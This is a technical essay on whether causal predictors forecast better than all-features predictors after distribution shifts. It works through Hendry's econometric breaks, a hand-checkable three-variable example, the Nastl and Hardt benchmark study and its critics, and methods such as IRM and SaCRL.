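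worst-case MSFE = ½[R₁(b) + R₂(b)] + (γ/2) D(b)

The first term is the average training error. D(b) penalizes distance from a solution, b*, at which a small change in the coefficients would affect both errors equally. The penalty is heaviest in the directions where the inputs differ most between the environments. A larger γ allows for new environments that go further beyond the training pair in those directions.

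With a single input, let g be the average of X² in an environment and z the average of XY. Then

b* = (z₁ − z₂) / (g₁ − g₂)

and the estimator is a weighted average. Least squares gets a weight of g₁ + g₂, and b* gets a weight of γ|g₁ − g₂|.

The example with the hidden variable H shows how b* can recover a causal effect. Suppose A is 0 in one environment, so that g is 2 and z is 4, and the average of A² is 4 in the other, so that g is 6 and z is 8. Least squares on data from both environments gives 12/8 = 1.5. H adds 2 to z in each environment, so its contribution cancels when we subtract one z from the other. Dividing the difference in z by the difference in g gives b* = 4/4 = 1, the causal coefficient. With γ = 2, the estimate is 1.25.

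Berarducci and colleagues give three conditions under which b* is causal in general:

- The average outcome given its direct causes is linear and the same in every environment.
- The average product of each input with the causal model's residual is also the same in every environment.
- The two environments differ in every direction of the inputs.

The second and third are enough for the algebra to work. In the example, H violates the first, but b* is still causal.

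The worst-case formula explicitly requires much less than the other methods, only finite means and variances, but its definition of the new environments adds a restriction. The penalty at b* is zero for every γ, so the formula covers only environments in which b* predicts at least as well as it did on average in training. If a break makes b* less accurate than that, no choice of γ brings the new environment within the guarantee. This limit on the error of b* also prevents the class of covered environments from growing to include every distribution with finite variance, which the paper suggests might happen.

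A test of prediction used the same cell data, with 11,485 unperturbed cells as one training environment and 1,120 perturbed cells as the other. Least squares had a lower error than causal regularization in 75.3% of 417 new environments, although most of the differences were small. With only 100 training cells from each environment, least squares had the lower error in 22.8%, and causal regularization considerably reduced several of the largest errors.

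The paper attributes this reversal to sampling noise in least squares when data are scarce. If so, at least part of the gain comes from more stable estimation rather than better knowledge of the causes. More than half of the new environments in the full-data test also lay outside the class the guarantee covers, by the paper's approximate classification. The share of environments in which it wins is an odd measure for a method that minimises the worst error.

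A second test used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose causal graph is known from how it was built. The outcome was the infrared light measured at one sensor, and 5 of the 17 inputs were its direct causes. Berarducci and colleagues fitted their model to each of the 1,378 possible pairs of 53 environments and checked which inputs it marked as relevant. Cross-validation chose a penalty above zero in 857 pairs, so the method differed from least squares in those pairs.

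| Average over 857 pairs | Least squares | Causal regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Direct causes correctly marked | 64.7% | 63.7% |
| Other inputs correctly left out | 64.1% | 68.1% |

This is about half a false cause fewer per model. The paper reports a very small p-value for the improvement, but the pairs share environments and so are not independent. The tunnel was also an easy case for least squares, because the inputs included no effects of the infrared reading that could mislead it. The test measured how well the method identifies causes, which is weak evidence of its accuracy after a shift.

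### When the outcome's own mechanism breaks

Hendry's exchange-rate example violates the first premise, because output stops depending on one variable and starts depending on another. The minimax theorem does not apply to this case. It covers location shifts that come from a change in the mean of a cause, but not those that come from a change in the intercept of the outcome's equation.

An effect of the outcome can be useful in this situation. In a simulation by Berarducci and colleagues, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the second environment shifts all three. The causal coefficients are 1 for X₁ and 0 for X₂, but the estimated b* is 0.44 for X₁ and −0.92 for X₂. X₂ gets a large weight because it moves when Y moves, and so reveals part of the shift. Last period's output helped Hendry's forecaster for much the same reason.

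Shen and colleagues give a similar example in which disturbances directly affect the outcome. The error of the causal coefficient grows with the size of the disturbance, and DRIG is clearly more accurate. Both methods can learn to protect against such disturbances only if the training data already contain shifts in the outcome, and they protect only against further shifts of a similar kind.

Past data can at least show whether the outcome's mechanism has been stable so far. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, allow any mechanism to change, including the outcome's. They add the date or environment label to the causal graph as a variable. If another variable remains associated with this label whichever other variables the analyst holds fixed, they conclude that its mechanism has changed. Hendry's forecaster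 could in principle detect the switch from exchange rates to interest rates this way, but only after collecting enough observations from the new relation.

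## Which predictor survives which change: a worked example

The theory of invariance and the econometric theory of breaks mostly concern changes in different equations. An invented system with three variables lets us compare them and is small enough that every figure can be checked by hand.

### Three variables and four predictors

X has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. The other two variables follow from it:

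Y = X + U

W = Y + V

U and V are noise terms with the same distribution as X. All three are independent of each other and across periods. Y is the outcome, X is its cause and W is its effect. The forecaster sees both X and W before Y, which is possible because an effect can be recorded before its cause. For example, a grid operator knows how much electricity a country used last quarter before statisticians publish that quarter's output.

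The causal predictor forecasts that Y will equal X. Its error is U, so its MSFE is 1.

The all-features predictor also uses the gap W − X, which equals U + V. Because U and V have the same variance, the best estimate of U is half the gap, and the forecast is

X + (W − X)/2 = (X + W)/2

The error is (U − V)/2, which has a variance of 0.5.

The other two predictors correct these by adding each one's last error to its next forecast. The corrected causal predictor is a simple case of the strategy Hendry proposed in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, which combines causal information with a more robust device.

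### Changing one equation at a time

The table shows each predictor's MSFE when one equation changes and the forecaster keeps her old coefficients. The change has already lasted one period, so the most recent error reflects it.

| Change | Causal | All-features | Corrected causal | Corrected all-features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean of X moves by any amount | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
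| W's intercept rises by 3 | 1 | 2.75 | 2 | 1 |
| Y's intercept rises by 3 | 10 | 2.75 | 2 | 1 |
| W's link to Y reverses (W = −Y + V) | 1 | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |

**No change.** A correction combines this period's noise with last period's, which doubles the error variance.

**Mean of X.** Neither U nor (U − V)/2 contains X, so the errors stay the same. Y and both forecasts move together.

When W's intercept changes, the all-features forecast rises by 1.5 but Y doesn't move, so the MSFE is 0.5 + 1.5² = 2.75. The last forecast error contains the same 1.5, so adding that error to the next forecast removes the bias.

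When Y's intercept rises by 3, the causal forecast doesn't change, so its MSFE is 1 + 3² = 10. W rises with Y, which raises the all-features forecast by 1.5, half the increase in Y. The MSFE of the all-features forecast is therefore 2.75 again.

**Reversed link.** W is now −X − U + V, so X cancels out of (X + W)/2 and the forecast is (V − U)/2. The error is X + 1.5U − 0.5V, with a variance of 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. The error averages zero, so a correction removes no bias and only doubles the variance.

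In the first period of the shift in Y, the last forecast error still comes from before the shift, so the corrections add noise and remove no bias. The four MSFEs, in the order of the table, are 10, 2.75, 11 and 3.25. The all-features predictor does best because W already reflects the shift.

### Where the two theories apply

The causal predictor's MSFE is 1 in every row except the one where Y's own equation changes. The worst-case guarantee covers the other rows but not the shift in Y's intercept or Hendry's exchange-rate example, so the two theories do not contradict each other.

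The econometric comparison also includes a different rival, the no-change forecast, which here has an MSFE of 4 in every row because its error is the difference between two independent values of Y, each with variance 2. It beats the causal predictor after the shift in Y (4 against 10) but does worse in every other row. The corrected causal predictor, with an MSFE of 2, beats the no-change forecast in every row. If X were persistent, with a correlation of r between successive values, the no-change forecast's MSFE would be 4 − 2r, which is still above 2 for any r below 1. The econometric result therefore supports correcting a causal model after a break in the outcome, but gives only weak support for dropping its causal variables.

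W helps after the shift in Y because the two shift together, so their difference does not change. Hendry calls this kind of cancellation "co-breaking". An effect of the outcome co-breaks with it as long as the effect's own equation stays the same.

The forecaster cannot check this condition from X and W alone, because a rise of 3 in the intercept of either Y's or W's equation raises the average gap between W and X by 3. She needs to see Y to tell which equation has changed. The all-features forecast rises by 1.5 in both cases, which is too much if W's equation changed and too little if Y's did.

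If Y's intercept rises by a and W's rises by b at the same time, the all-features predictor has a bias of (a − b)/2. The bias is zero when a = b = 3. When a = 3 and b = −3, the bias is 3 and the MSFE is 9.5, only slightly better than the causal predictor's 10.

*Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (2020) contains two examples of this kind. In both, every input is an effect of the outcome, so the causal predictor has no inputs to use and always forecasts zero. When only the effects shifted, the causal predictor's MSFE stayed at 0.2, while the MSFE of a regression on the effects rose from 0.04 to 2.6. When the outcome shifted as well, the causal predictor's MSFE was 1.2 and the regression's was 0.2.

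The second result depends on two details of the example. The outcome's mean went from 1 to −1, so forecasting with the training average instead of zero would have given an MSFE of 0.2 + 2² = 4.2. The regression gave its two effects opposite weights, and the shifts in their intercepts cancelled out. If the shifts had reinforced each other, the regression would have done much worse.

### How large the change has to be

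If only W's intercept changes, by b, the all-features predictor has an MSFE of 0.5 + b²/4. This exceeds the causal predictor's MSFE only when |b| > √2, a fairly large shift of about 1.4 standard deviations of the noise in W.

Butler and colleagues write that if a shift affects how a disease produces a symptom, the symptom cannot be used to detect the disease, though they add that a weak shift may require little adaptation. In this system, the claim about symptoms is too strong when the shift in W's intercept is smaller than √2, and also when it is larger if the forecaster can correct her forecasts.

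With more effects, the threshold can be higher. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar system with two causes and two effects, where one effect shifts by t and the other is stable. The causal predictor's error is 1 and the all-features predictor's is 1/3 + t²/9, so the causal predictor is more accurate only if t is above about 2.4. A predictor that uses the causes and the stable effect has an error of 0.5, which is lower than the all-features predictor's once t exceeds about 1.2. After a large shift, it is therefore best to drop the effect that shifted and keep the other, but the forecaster has to know which effect shifted.

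The link between Y and W doesn't have to reverse to do damage. If W = cY + V, the all-features predictor's MSFE is

[(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1]/4

The MSFE is 0.5 at the original value of c = 1, rises above 1 when c falls below about 0.38, and reaches 1.5 if the link disappears.

In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) simulated reversals in a linear system of the same shape, with larger noise. The error of ordinary least squares rose from 2.86 to 9.17 when the effect's link changed sign, and to 13.86 when the reversed link was also twice as strong. The true causal predictor's error stayed at about 4.01 throughout.

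A reversed effect is still informative, as Yang and colleagues note about their own shifts. In the X, Y, W system, the old predictor fails after the reversal because its coefficient on W has the wrong sign. The forecast (X − W)/2 would then have an MSFE of 0.5, as low as before the reversal.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, also tested a reversal. They generated an outcome from one causal feature and several "non-causal" ones, then reversed the coefficients of the non-causal features in the test data. The all-features predictor predicted better than the causal predictor without the reversal and worse with it. But their equation computes the outcome from the non-causal features too. If that equation is read as a structural equation, those features are causes, and the reversal changes the mechanism that produces the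 outcome. The reversal didn't hurt the causal predictor because that predictor left out the features whose coefficients changed, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that such features will usually be effects of the outcome.

### When a correction makes things worse

A full correction lowers the MSFE only if the average product of two successive errors is more than half the average squared error. A large, stable offset meets this condition, but the errors after the reversal don't because they are independent from one period to the next.

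This depends on X having a mean of zero. A shift in X's mean was harmless before the link reversed, but if the mean moves to m afterwards, the all-features predictor has a bias of m and an MSFE of 3.5 + m². The corrected version's MSFE stays at 7, so the correction helps once m is above about 1.9.

A correction that has worked well can also stop working. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* simulates a break that reduces the persistence of two processes from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.1. A fixed partial correction lowered the MSFE by 27% over the whole sample, but raised it by 11% after the break. Estimating the size of the correction from past errors did worse, raising it by 21%.

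A forecaster who doesn't know which equation has changed could use recent errors to set the size of the correction. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, do this for models that can't be retrained. They average the original forecast with two corrected versions, one using a correction learned from past data and the other a correction based on recent errors, and shift weight away from whichever of the three has been less accurate. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, the change in error ranged from a 0.15% increase to an 11.5% reduction. On forecasts of European electricity demand, the average improved accuracy in all seven zones, but single corrections increased the error by up to 102% where the original forecast was already good. The method needs reliable outcome data. When it learned from provisional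 demand figures, it improved accuracy against the final figures in only four of the seven zones.

Kostin and colleagues prove that, for two candidates, the number of outcomes she needs grows in inverse proportion to the difference between their errors. After the shift in Y, the causal and all-features predictors have MSFEs of 10 and 2.75, so a few outcomes should be enough to choose between them. After a shift of 1.5 in W's intercept, their MSFEs are 1 and 1.06. Telling them apart would then take many more outcomes, but choosing the wrong one would raise the MSFE by only 0.06.

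### What the example leaves out

U stands for every cause of Y other than X, so a shift in the mean of any of them belongs in the row for Y's intercept. Machlanski and colleagues point out that forecasters can rarely claim to have observed every cause. If a hidden cause also affected X and raised the fitted slope from 1 to 1.5, an intervention that raised X by 3 would make the forecast 1.5 too high.

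The forecaster knows that X causes Y and Y causes W, but the training data would fit a chain from W to Y to X equally well. Yang and colleagues try to find the causal predictor from a single environment by requiring its average squared error to be the same whatever value it predicts. They warn that this cannot work for a linear system in which every variable is normally distributed, and in this example both the causal and the all-features predictor would pass the test.

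Yang and colleagues also trained neural networks on a non-linear system in which each input mixed information about a cause and an effect. The true causal function had an error of about 1 under every shift. Their method, at the penalty that worked best, had an error of 2.30 in the worst of three shifts and 1.46 without a shift. An ordinary network had errors of 5.01 and 0.50 in the same two cases. The method therefore gave only part of the true causal function's protection against shifts, and it was much less accurate than the ordinary network when nothing changed.

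Estimation error multiplies the MSFE in this system by 1 + k/(n − k − 1) when k coefficients are estimated from n observations and the means are known to be zero. This hardly affects the ranking in training, where the all-features predictor has the lower MSFE with five or more observations. After the reversal, a forecaster who refitted the all-features predictor to new data alone would beat the causal predictor once she had six new observations. But she would have to know when the reversal happened, and with dozens of inputs she would need far more data.

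**Repeated breaks.** Castle and colleagues warn that intercept corrections can worsen the effect of a break on forecasts when a process switches between regimes. Suppose Y's intercept alternates between 0 and 3 every period. The correction uses the last error, which always comes from the wrong regime, so the corrected causal predictor has an MSFE of 11 in every period, compared with an average of 5.5 without the correction. The uncorrected all-features predictor has an average MSFE of about 1.6, because W moves with Y in the same period.

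## What experiments with learned models found

In the X, Y, W system, the best predictor depends on which equation changes. Researchers can seldom tell from real data which equation has changed, so they train models in one environment and measure their accuracy in another. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks and found none in which a causal predictor beat one that used all the features. Critics replied that many of the features in the study were not causal in the sense the theory requires.

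### Sorting the inputs

Fourteen of the 16 tasks come from TableShift, a collection of datasets, each with a built-in shift, such as from one region or type of health insurance to another. In every task, the models predict a yes-or-no outcome from tables of survey answers, medical records or similar data.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs using published research, official sources and advice from a doctor. They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. Their "arguably causal" set adds to these the inputs that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. They called an input anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is unlikely to affect the outcome.

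The diabetes task has 25 inputs. Four are causal: education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The arguably causal set has 17, including these four. Body mass index is only arguably causal because obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Six inputs are anti-causal, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol and past strokes. The last two, the state and the survey year, fit none of these groups.

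For each set of inputs, the procedure was as follows:

1. Split the data from the training environment into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.
2. Fit 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task has several training environments, and try 50 settings for each. The models include boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift.
3. For each kind of model, keep the setting with the highest validation accuracy in the training environment.
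4. Measure accuracy on the test data from the training environment and on data from the new one.

Nastl and Hardt chose the models' settings without using any data from the new environment, like someone who has to deploy a model before seeing any outcomes there. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 468,000 for robustness checks.

### Accuracy and shift gaps

In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used all features had the highest accuracy in both environments, within error bars. The arguably causal inputs likewise did at least as well as the smaller causal set in every task. Nastl and Hardt show these accuracies only in charts. The charts for the new environment span about one percentage point for diabetes (82.5% to 83.5%) and 20 for income (60% to 80%), so the choice of inputs mattered much more in some tasks than in others.

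They do list how much accuracy a constant predictor loses in each of the 16 tasks. This predictor gives everyone the outcome that was more common in training, so it loses accuracy only when that outcome becomes less common. The table shows six of these tasks.

| Task | Training environment | New environment | Inputs: all / arguably causal / causal | Constant predictor's loss (percentage points) |
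|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | White respondents | Other racial groups | 25 / 17 / 4 | 4.70 |
| Death in hospital | Patients not on Medicare | Medicare patients | 7,491 / 1,445 / 5 | 3.85 |
| Sepsis | Up to 47 hours in intensive care | More than 47 hours | 40 / 39 / 5 | 6.40 |
| Correct answer in an online exercise | About 700 schools | 10 other schools | 15 / 13 / 9 | 13.18 |
| Household income relative to the poverty line | US citizens | Non-citizens | 54 / 43 / 15 | 21.59 |
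| Use of health care | Public insurance | Private insurance | 218 / 129 / 20 | −4.01 (a gain) |

In seven tasks, the all-features predictor had a significantly smaller shift gap, meaning it lost less accuracy under distribution shift, than the causal predictor. This doesn't follow from accuracy alone, since a less accurate model can have a smaller gap. The gaps of the all-features and arguably causal predictors were indistinguishable in 15 tasks.

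The causal predictor had the smaller gap only when predicting death in hospital. For that task it used age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, and it predicted survival for everyone. It lost little accuracy because it had learned few relationships that could fail to hold, and the all-features predictor was still more accurate for the Medicare patients. A small shift gap is therefore poor evidence of a good model unless accuracy in the new environment is also high.

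In seven tasks, the causal predictors did little more than predict the majority outcome. This is partly because the study measured accuracy. If 12% of people have diabetes and a risk factor triples that to 36%, the most accurate prediction for someone with the risk factor is still "no diabetes". Knowing about the factor would greatly improve a forecast of probabilities, but it doesn't change accuracy. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusion with balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for people with the outcome and the accuracy for people without it. But a model that predicts the same outcome for everyone scores 50% on that measure, however well it ranks their risks. The study leaves open how the predictors would compare on AUC or squared error.

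The causal sets were also much smaller, so the comparison mixes the effect of using causal predictors with the effect of having less information. Comparing each causal set with non-causal sets of the same size would help separate these effects.

### Why effects of the outcome helped

Five tasks had anti-causal inputs. Used alone, these inputs predicted no better than a constant in the training environment, and in two tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal inputs raised accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks.

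The 50% threshold may explain part of this. High blood pressure alone seldom makes diabetes more likely than not, but it can change the prediction for someone whose weight and inactivity already put their risk near 40%.

The choice of environments may also favour effects as predictors. The hypertension models were trained on people who were underweight or of normal weight and tested on people who were overweight or obese. Excess weight raises blood pressure, but body mass index was not among the inputs because it defined the environments. Two people with identical causal inputs could therefore have different risks in the two environments. This resembles the rise in Y's intercept in the worked example, where the all-features predictor beat the causal one. The minimax theorem assumes that such changes do not occur.

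Nastl and Hardt also removed inputs one at a time to see which non-causal ones mattered. Accuracy in the new environment fell significantly when they removed marital status from the income task, for example, or the hospital's identity from the sepsis task. They suggest that marital status is linked to socio-economic circumstances and that hospitals serve populations with different risks. If so, these inputs are proxies for causes missing from the data, as Hendry's non-causal variables are in a stationary process.

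### Checks on the sorting

Deciding which inputs are causal involves judgement, so Nastl and Hardt tested whether a single mistake could have produced the result. They removed each causal input in turn, and separately added each remaining input to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks. Almost none of these alternative sets gave a predictor that significantly beat the one using all inputs.

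The exceptions all came from the online exercises, where models predicted better for new schools without the input that records which skill a question tests. That skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly, but the mix of skills differed greatly between schools. A model may have seen too few examples of some skills to estimate their effects, which would make this the estimation problem that Schölkopf and colleagues warned about.

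Algorithms that search for causes did not produce better sets of predictors. The invariance test of Peters and colleagues found causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run it. Two older algorithms, PC and FCI, use patterns of statistical independence in the data. Both identified high blood pressure as the only cause of diabetes, although Nastl and Hardt classify it as an effect of diabetes.

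In their own simulations, predictors that used all features were the most accurate in the new environment unless the shift affected only the anti-causal inputs. In that case, the causal predictor was more accurate, but only when the shift was strong. This agrees with the X, Y, W system, where W's intercept had to move by more than √2 before the causal predictor did better.

One proposed explanation for the results on real data is that if every environment is a reweighted version of the others, the best classifier in one is also the best in the rest. This is correct when the weights depend only on the inputs (covariate shift), but the best classifier can change when they also depend on the outcome, as in label shift. The constant predictor's losses show that the outcome became more or less common in many of these tasks. Covariate shift could have caused this, but the explanation needs evidence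 that it did.

### The reply

Machlanski and colleagues looked at income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks with the widest accuracy gaps between causal and all-features predictors. They used Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each input's relation to the outcome differed between environments. Several inputs in the causal sets had some of the largest differences, such as race and place of birth for income, and age for public health coverage. Many inputs outside the causal sets showed almost no difference.

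If the relation between an outcome and an input classified as causal changes across settings, the input may have been misclassified, or hidden variables may have affected both the inputs and the outcome. The relation can also change because the distribution of another cause differs between settings. Suppose Y = A + B, where A and B both cause Y, and the average of B is 0 in one region and 3 in another. The equation is the same in both regions, but for the same value of A, Y is on average 3 higher in the second. An unstable relation with one input therefore doesn't prove that the input was misclassified, because under the theory, stability is guaranteed only when all the causes are held fixed together.

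Machlanski and colleagues also fault the study for not checking whether the inputs were stable before including them. A forecaster can check stability across several training environments, but checking it in the new environment requires outcomes from there. Many of the 16 tasks had only one training environment, and in those with several, the invariance test usually found nothing. Machlanski and colleagues also argue that a real cause may be measured so noisily that it adds little to a prediction, while a clearly recorded effect adds a lot.

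Their simulated reversal restored the causal predictor's advantage, but it gives no reason to expect that inputs outside a causal set are usually the unstable ones, as the previous section explained.

The reply explains why the study does not refute the theory, and Nastl and Hardt accept that it does not. They wrote that their results cast doubt on whether the theory's assumptions are realistic, and that its supporters should now provide real datasets where causal methods succeed. Their evidence about which predictors to use in practice is stronger than the reply's. A forecaster with similar data would have made better predictions by using all the available predictors than by using only the causal ones, and Machlanski and colleagues do not offer a different causal selection that predicts better on any of the 16 tasks.

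Causal effects may also vary between places. Nastl and Hardt mention smaller school classes, which may improve results much more in Tennessee than in California. If such variation is common in social data, even a complete and correct list of causes would not give a stable predictor unless it included whatever makes the effect vary.

### Benchmarks with and without reversals

A benchmark can favour a causal predictor only if the shift is strong enough to cancel the advantage of the extra inputs. Machlanski and colleagues cite Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), who discuss such a condition, called "spurious correlation reversal", in which a correlation that helped in training has to mislead in the test. In the worked example, the link between W and Y did not have to reverse fully, but a mild weakening was not enough.

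*Spawrious* (2023) had already made a similar criticism of image benchmarks. Most of the datasets in DomainBed, a widely used collection, test models on new kinds of images without deliberately reversing a misleading correlation. Two other popular datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, contain misleading correlations but have no unseen test environment. Finding no advantage for causal methods on such data is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after a reversal.

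Conversely, a benchmark with a built-in reversal provides little evidence of how often reversals occur. Nastl and Hardt suggest a real case that might be a better test. A hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, and models trained on its raw records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate. Models that first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity stayed surprisingly accurate. The grouping may have worked by recovering the underlying causes, or just by making the old and new records comparable.

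The best-known artificial reversal uses coloured digits. The task is to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and the experimenter colours each image red or green. In one version, the colour matches the correct class in 90% of images in the first training environment, 80% in the second, and only 10% in the test set. A classifier that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average in training and 10% of the time in the test.

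How hard this test is depends largely on the choice of training environments. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), standard methods failed in the reversed environment when every training environment linked colour and class in the same direction. Adding another environment with a weaker link in the same direction did not solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed link brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy.

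### Invariant risk minimization

A model that learns from images computes its own features from the pixels, and these may mix shape with colour, so it has no named inputs to sort into causal and non-causal. In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to make such a model learn features whose relation to the outcome is stable. IRM seeks features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment.

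Checking this exactly is hard, so the usual version of IRM checks whether rescaling the prediction would improve it. Let φ be the model's prediction and Rₑ(wφ) its error in environment e after multiplication by w. The model minimises

Σₑ Rₑ(φ) + λ Σₑ [dRₑ(wφ)/dw at w = 1]²

The first sum is the training error. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization, minimizes only this sum. The second sum is zero if scaling the prediction slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. A larger λ gives the second sum more weight.

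For squared error, the derivative is −2E[φ(Y − φ)], so IRM is easy to apply to the X, Y, W system. Suppose W = Y + V in one training environment and W = V, which is pure noise, in the other.

| Predictor | Error when W = Y + V | Error when W = V | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All-features, (X + W)/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The IRM objective is the same for both predictors at every λ. If the link later reverses, the all-features predictor's error rises to 3.5, while the causal predictor's stays at 1. So IRM can fail to distinguish a stable predictor from an unstable one, even with unlimited data and no link in half of that data.

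A third environment with W = 0.5Y + V would separate them. The all-features predictor has an error of 0.875 there, lower than the causal predictor's, but its derivative is −0.25, which adds 0.0625λ to its objective. The causal predictor has the lower objective if λ is above 2.

Rosenfeld and colleagues identified major failure cases of IRM in 2021, and other researchers have since proposed many variants. IRM can fail because it requires P(Y|φ) to be the same in every environment, which may be the wrong invariance for the data. In the bowel-leak example, label shift more than halved the probability of a leak given the same blood result. IRM would penalize a model trained on both periods for using the blood result, and the model could avoid the penalty by ignoring the result.

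Early experiments were also discouraging. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM and other domain generalization methods on image datasets and found that none consistently beat ordinary training. Gardner and colleagues reported much the same for tabular data in 2023. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), domain generalization methods significantly beat ordinary training only when an artificial correlation was extreme and then flipped. In those cases, ordinary training did worse than chance, but the domain generalization methods still did much worse than a model trained without the artificial correlation.

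Nastl and Hardt tested IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training environments. None improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal inputs. Their accuracy usually fell between that of the causal and the arguably causal predictors. The methods may have learned something like the causal features, or they may have predicted poorly.

### Choosing which invariance to enforce

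Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that no single invariance suits every dataset. They distinguish three causal structures and give each its own requirement:

- If the outcome causes the inputs, the learned features should have the same distribution in every environment among cases with the same outcome.
- If the inputs cause the outcome and a hidden variable affects the inputs, the outcome should have the same distribution in every environment given the features. This is IRM's requirement.
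- If a hidden variable affects both the outcome and some of its effects, the features should have the same distribution in every environment overall.

The SaCRL method measures how badly the current features violate each requirement. It gives the most weight to the requirement with the smallest violation, and shifts that weight as training proceeds. The reasoning is that a model can meet the right requirement and still predict well, but must discard useful information to meet a wrong one.

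They tested this on coloured digits, which they treat as a case where the outcome causes the inputs. The table shows accuracy in the reversed environment, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | Invariance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 27.2% ± 11.3 |
| IRM | The wrong one | 21.3% ± 13.2 |
| CIRCE | The right one, fixed in advance | 10.3% ± 0.5 |
| SaCRL | Chosen from the data | 45.2% ± 10.0 |

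Behnam and Wang say IRM scored low because it enforces the wrong invariance. The difference from ordinary training is 5.9 points, but with five runs each and such large standard deviations, its standard error is nearly 8 points. CIRCE, which enforces the invariance they consider correct, scored lowest, with almost exactly the 10% accuracy that a classifier would get from colour alone. They attribute this to a fixed penalty too weak to overcome the colour shortcut within the training budget. That may be right, but then IRM's low score could also come from poor optimisation, and the experiment can't separate this from the choice of invariance.

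SaCRL was clearly more accurate than the other methods, but it still did worse than random guessing, which would be right about half the time because the two classes were nearly equal in size. Even SaCRL's features were therefore misleading on balance. Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of the penalty based on accuracy in the test environment, which a real forecaster could not do. This gives an advantage to methods that have a penalty to adjust.

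On three DomainBed datasets, IRM was within 0.4 points of ordinary training, which matches the older finding. SaCRL beat the best alternative by 2.1 to 4.2 points on average. All the methods in these tests used a fixed, pretrained image network and trained only the layers on top. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network on one split of one dataset, SaCRL lost its advantage, reaching 95.0% compared with 95.1% for ordinary training and 95.2% for IRM. They note that the test photos in that split resemble the images used in pretraining, which leaves little room for improvement.

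Causal features have been better predictors where researchers can check causation by experiment. In a neural network, they can alter an internal feature and see whether the output changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) used such features to predict whether a language model would answer correctly. Many internal features predicted correctness on familiar kinds of input, but very few still did on unfamiliar ones, and those few were the ones that affected the model's answers. On unfamiliar inputs, the causal features were significantly more accurate than non-causal ones, and the model's own confidence became much less informative. This is good evidence for causal predictors, although the setting is unusually favourable to them because the network's weights stay fixed and only its inputs change.

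*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) reports success with observational medical data. Its model, cDEEP, uses only direct causes as inputs. It was trained on patients aged 75 or younger and predicted accurately for older ones. The paper acknowledges that non-causal variables may contain information that the causal ones miss, and it also builds a version with all the inputs. Comparing the two versions is more important than measuring accuracy among older patients, which doesn't by itself show that leaving out the other inputs helped.

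### Tabular foundation models

Newer models for tabular data, called tabular foundation models, are pretrained on large numbers of tables. To make a prediction, such a model takes the labelled training cases as part of its input and does not update its weights. Many of these models are pretrained on synthetic tables generated from random structural causal models. Their training data therefore covers many causal structures, but the models still use every input when they predict.

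*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on three TableShift datasets, used to predict loan repayment, raised lead levels in children's blood, and voting. AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 in the new environment. The drop was largest for the shift from better-off to poorer children and smallest for the shift to voters in the American South. Models with a higher AUC in the training environment usually also had a higher AUC in the new one.

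These gaps look small, but Loza and colleagues didn't test boosted trees or other conventional models, so the experiment doesn't show whether foundation models degrade less than the alternatives. The loan test from the training environment has only 278 cases, which gives a standard error of at least 0.03 at an AUC of about 0.72, so some of the measured gaps could be chance. Loza and colleagues also state that every model got worse under shift, but their summary by type of pretraining includes models that slightly improved.

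The average gap was 0.012 for models pretrained on artificial data and 0.019 for those pretrained on real data, but this difference is too uncertain to credit to causal pretraining. The paper counts TabFM in the second group, yet describes it as trained on hundreds of millions of artificial datasets. The groups also contain few models, and not every model ran on every dataset.

*Beyond IID* (2026) makes the missing comparison between foundation models and conventional models, on 142 datasets. Some test on random cases, some on later dates, and some on whole held-out groups, such as all the records from one hospital or country. With up to 100,000 training cases, the foundation models were competitive or better overall. They fell behind tuned trees and conventional neural networks on larger datasets and on held-out groups. Their weak results on later dates mostly disappeared once the analysis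 accounted for dataset size.

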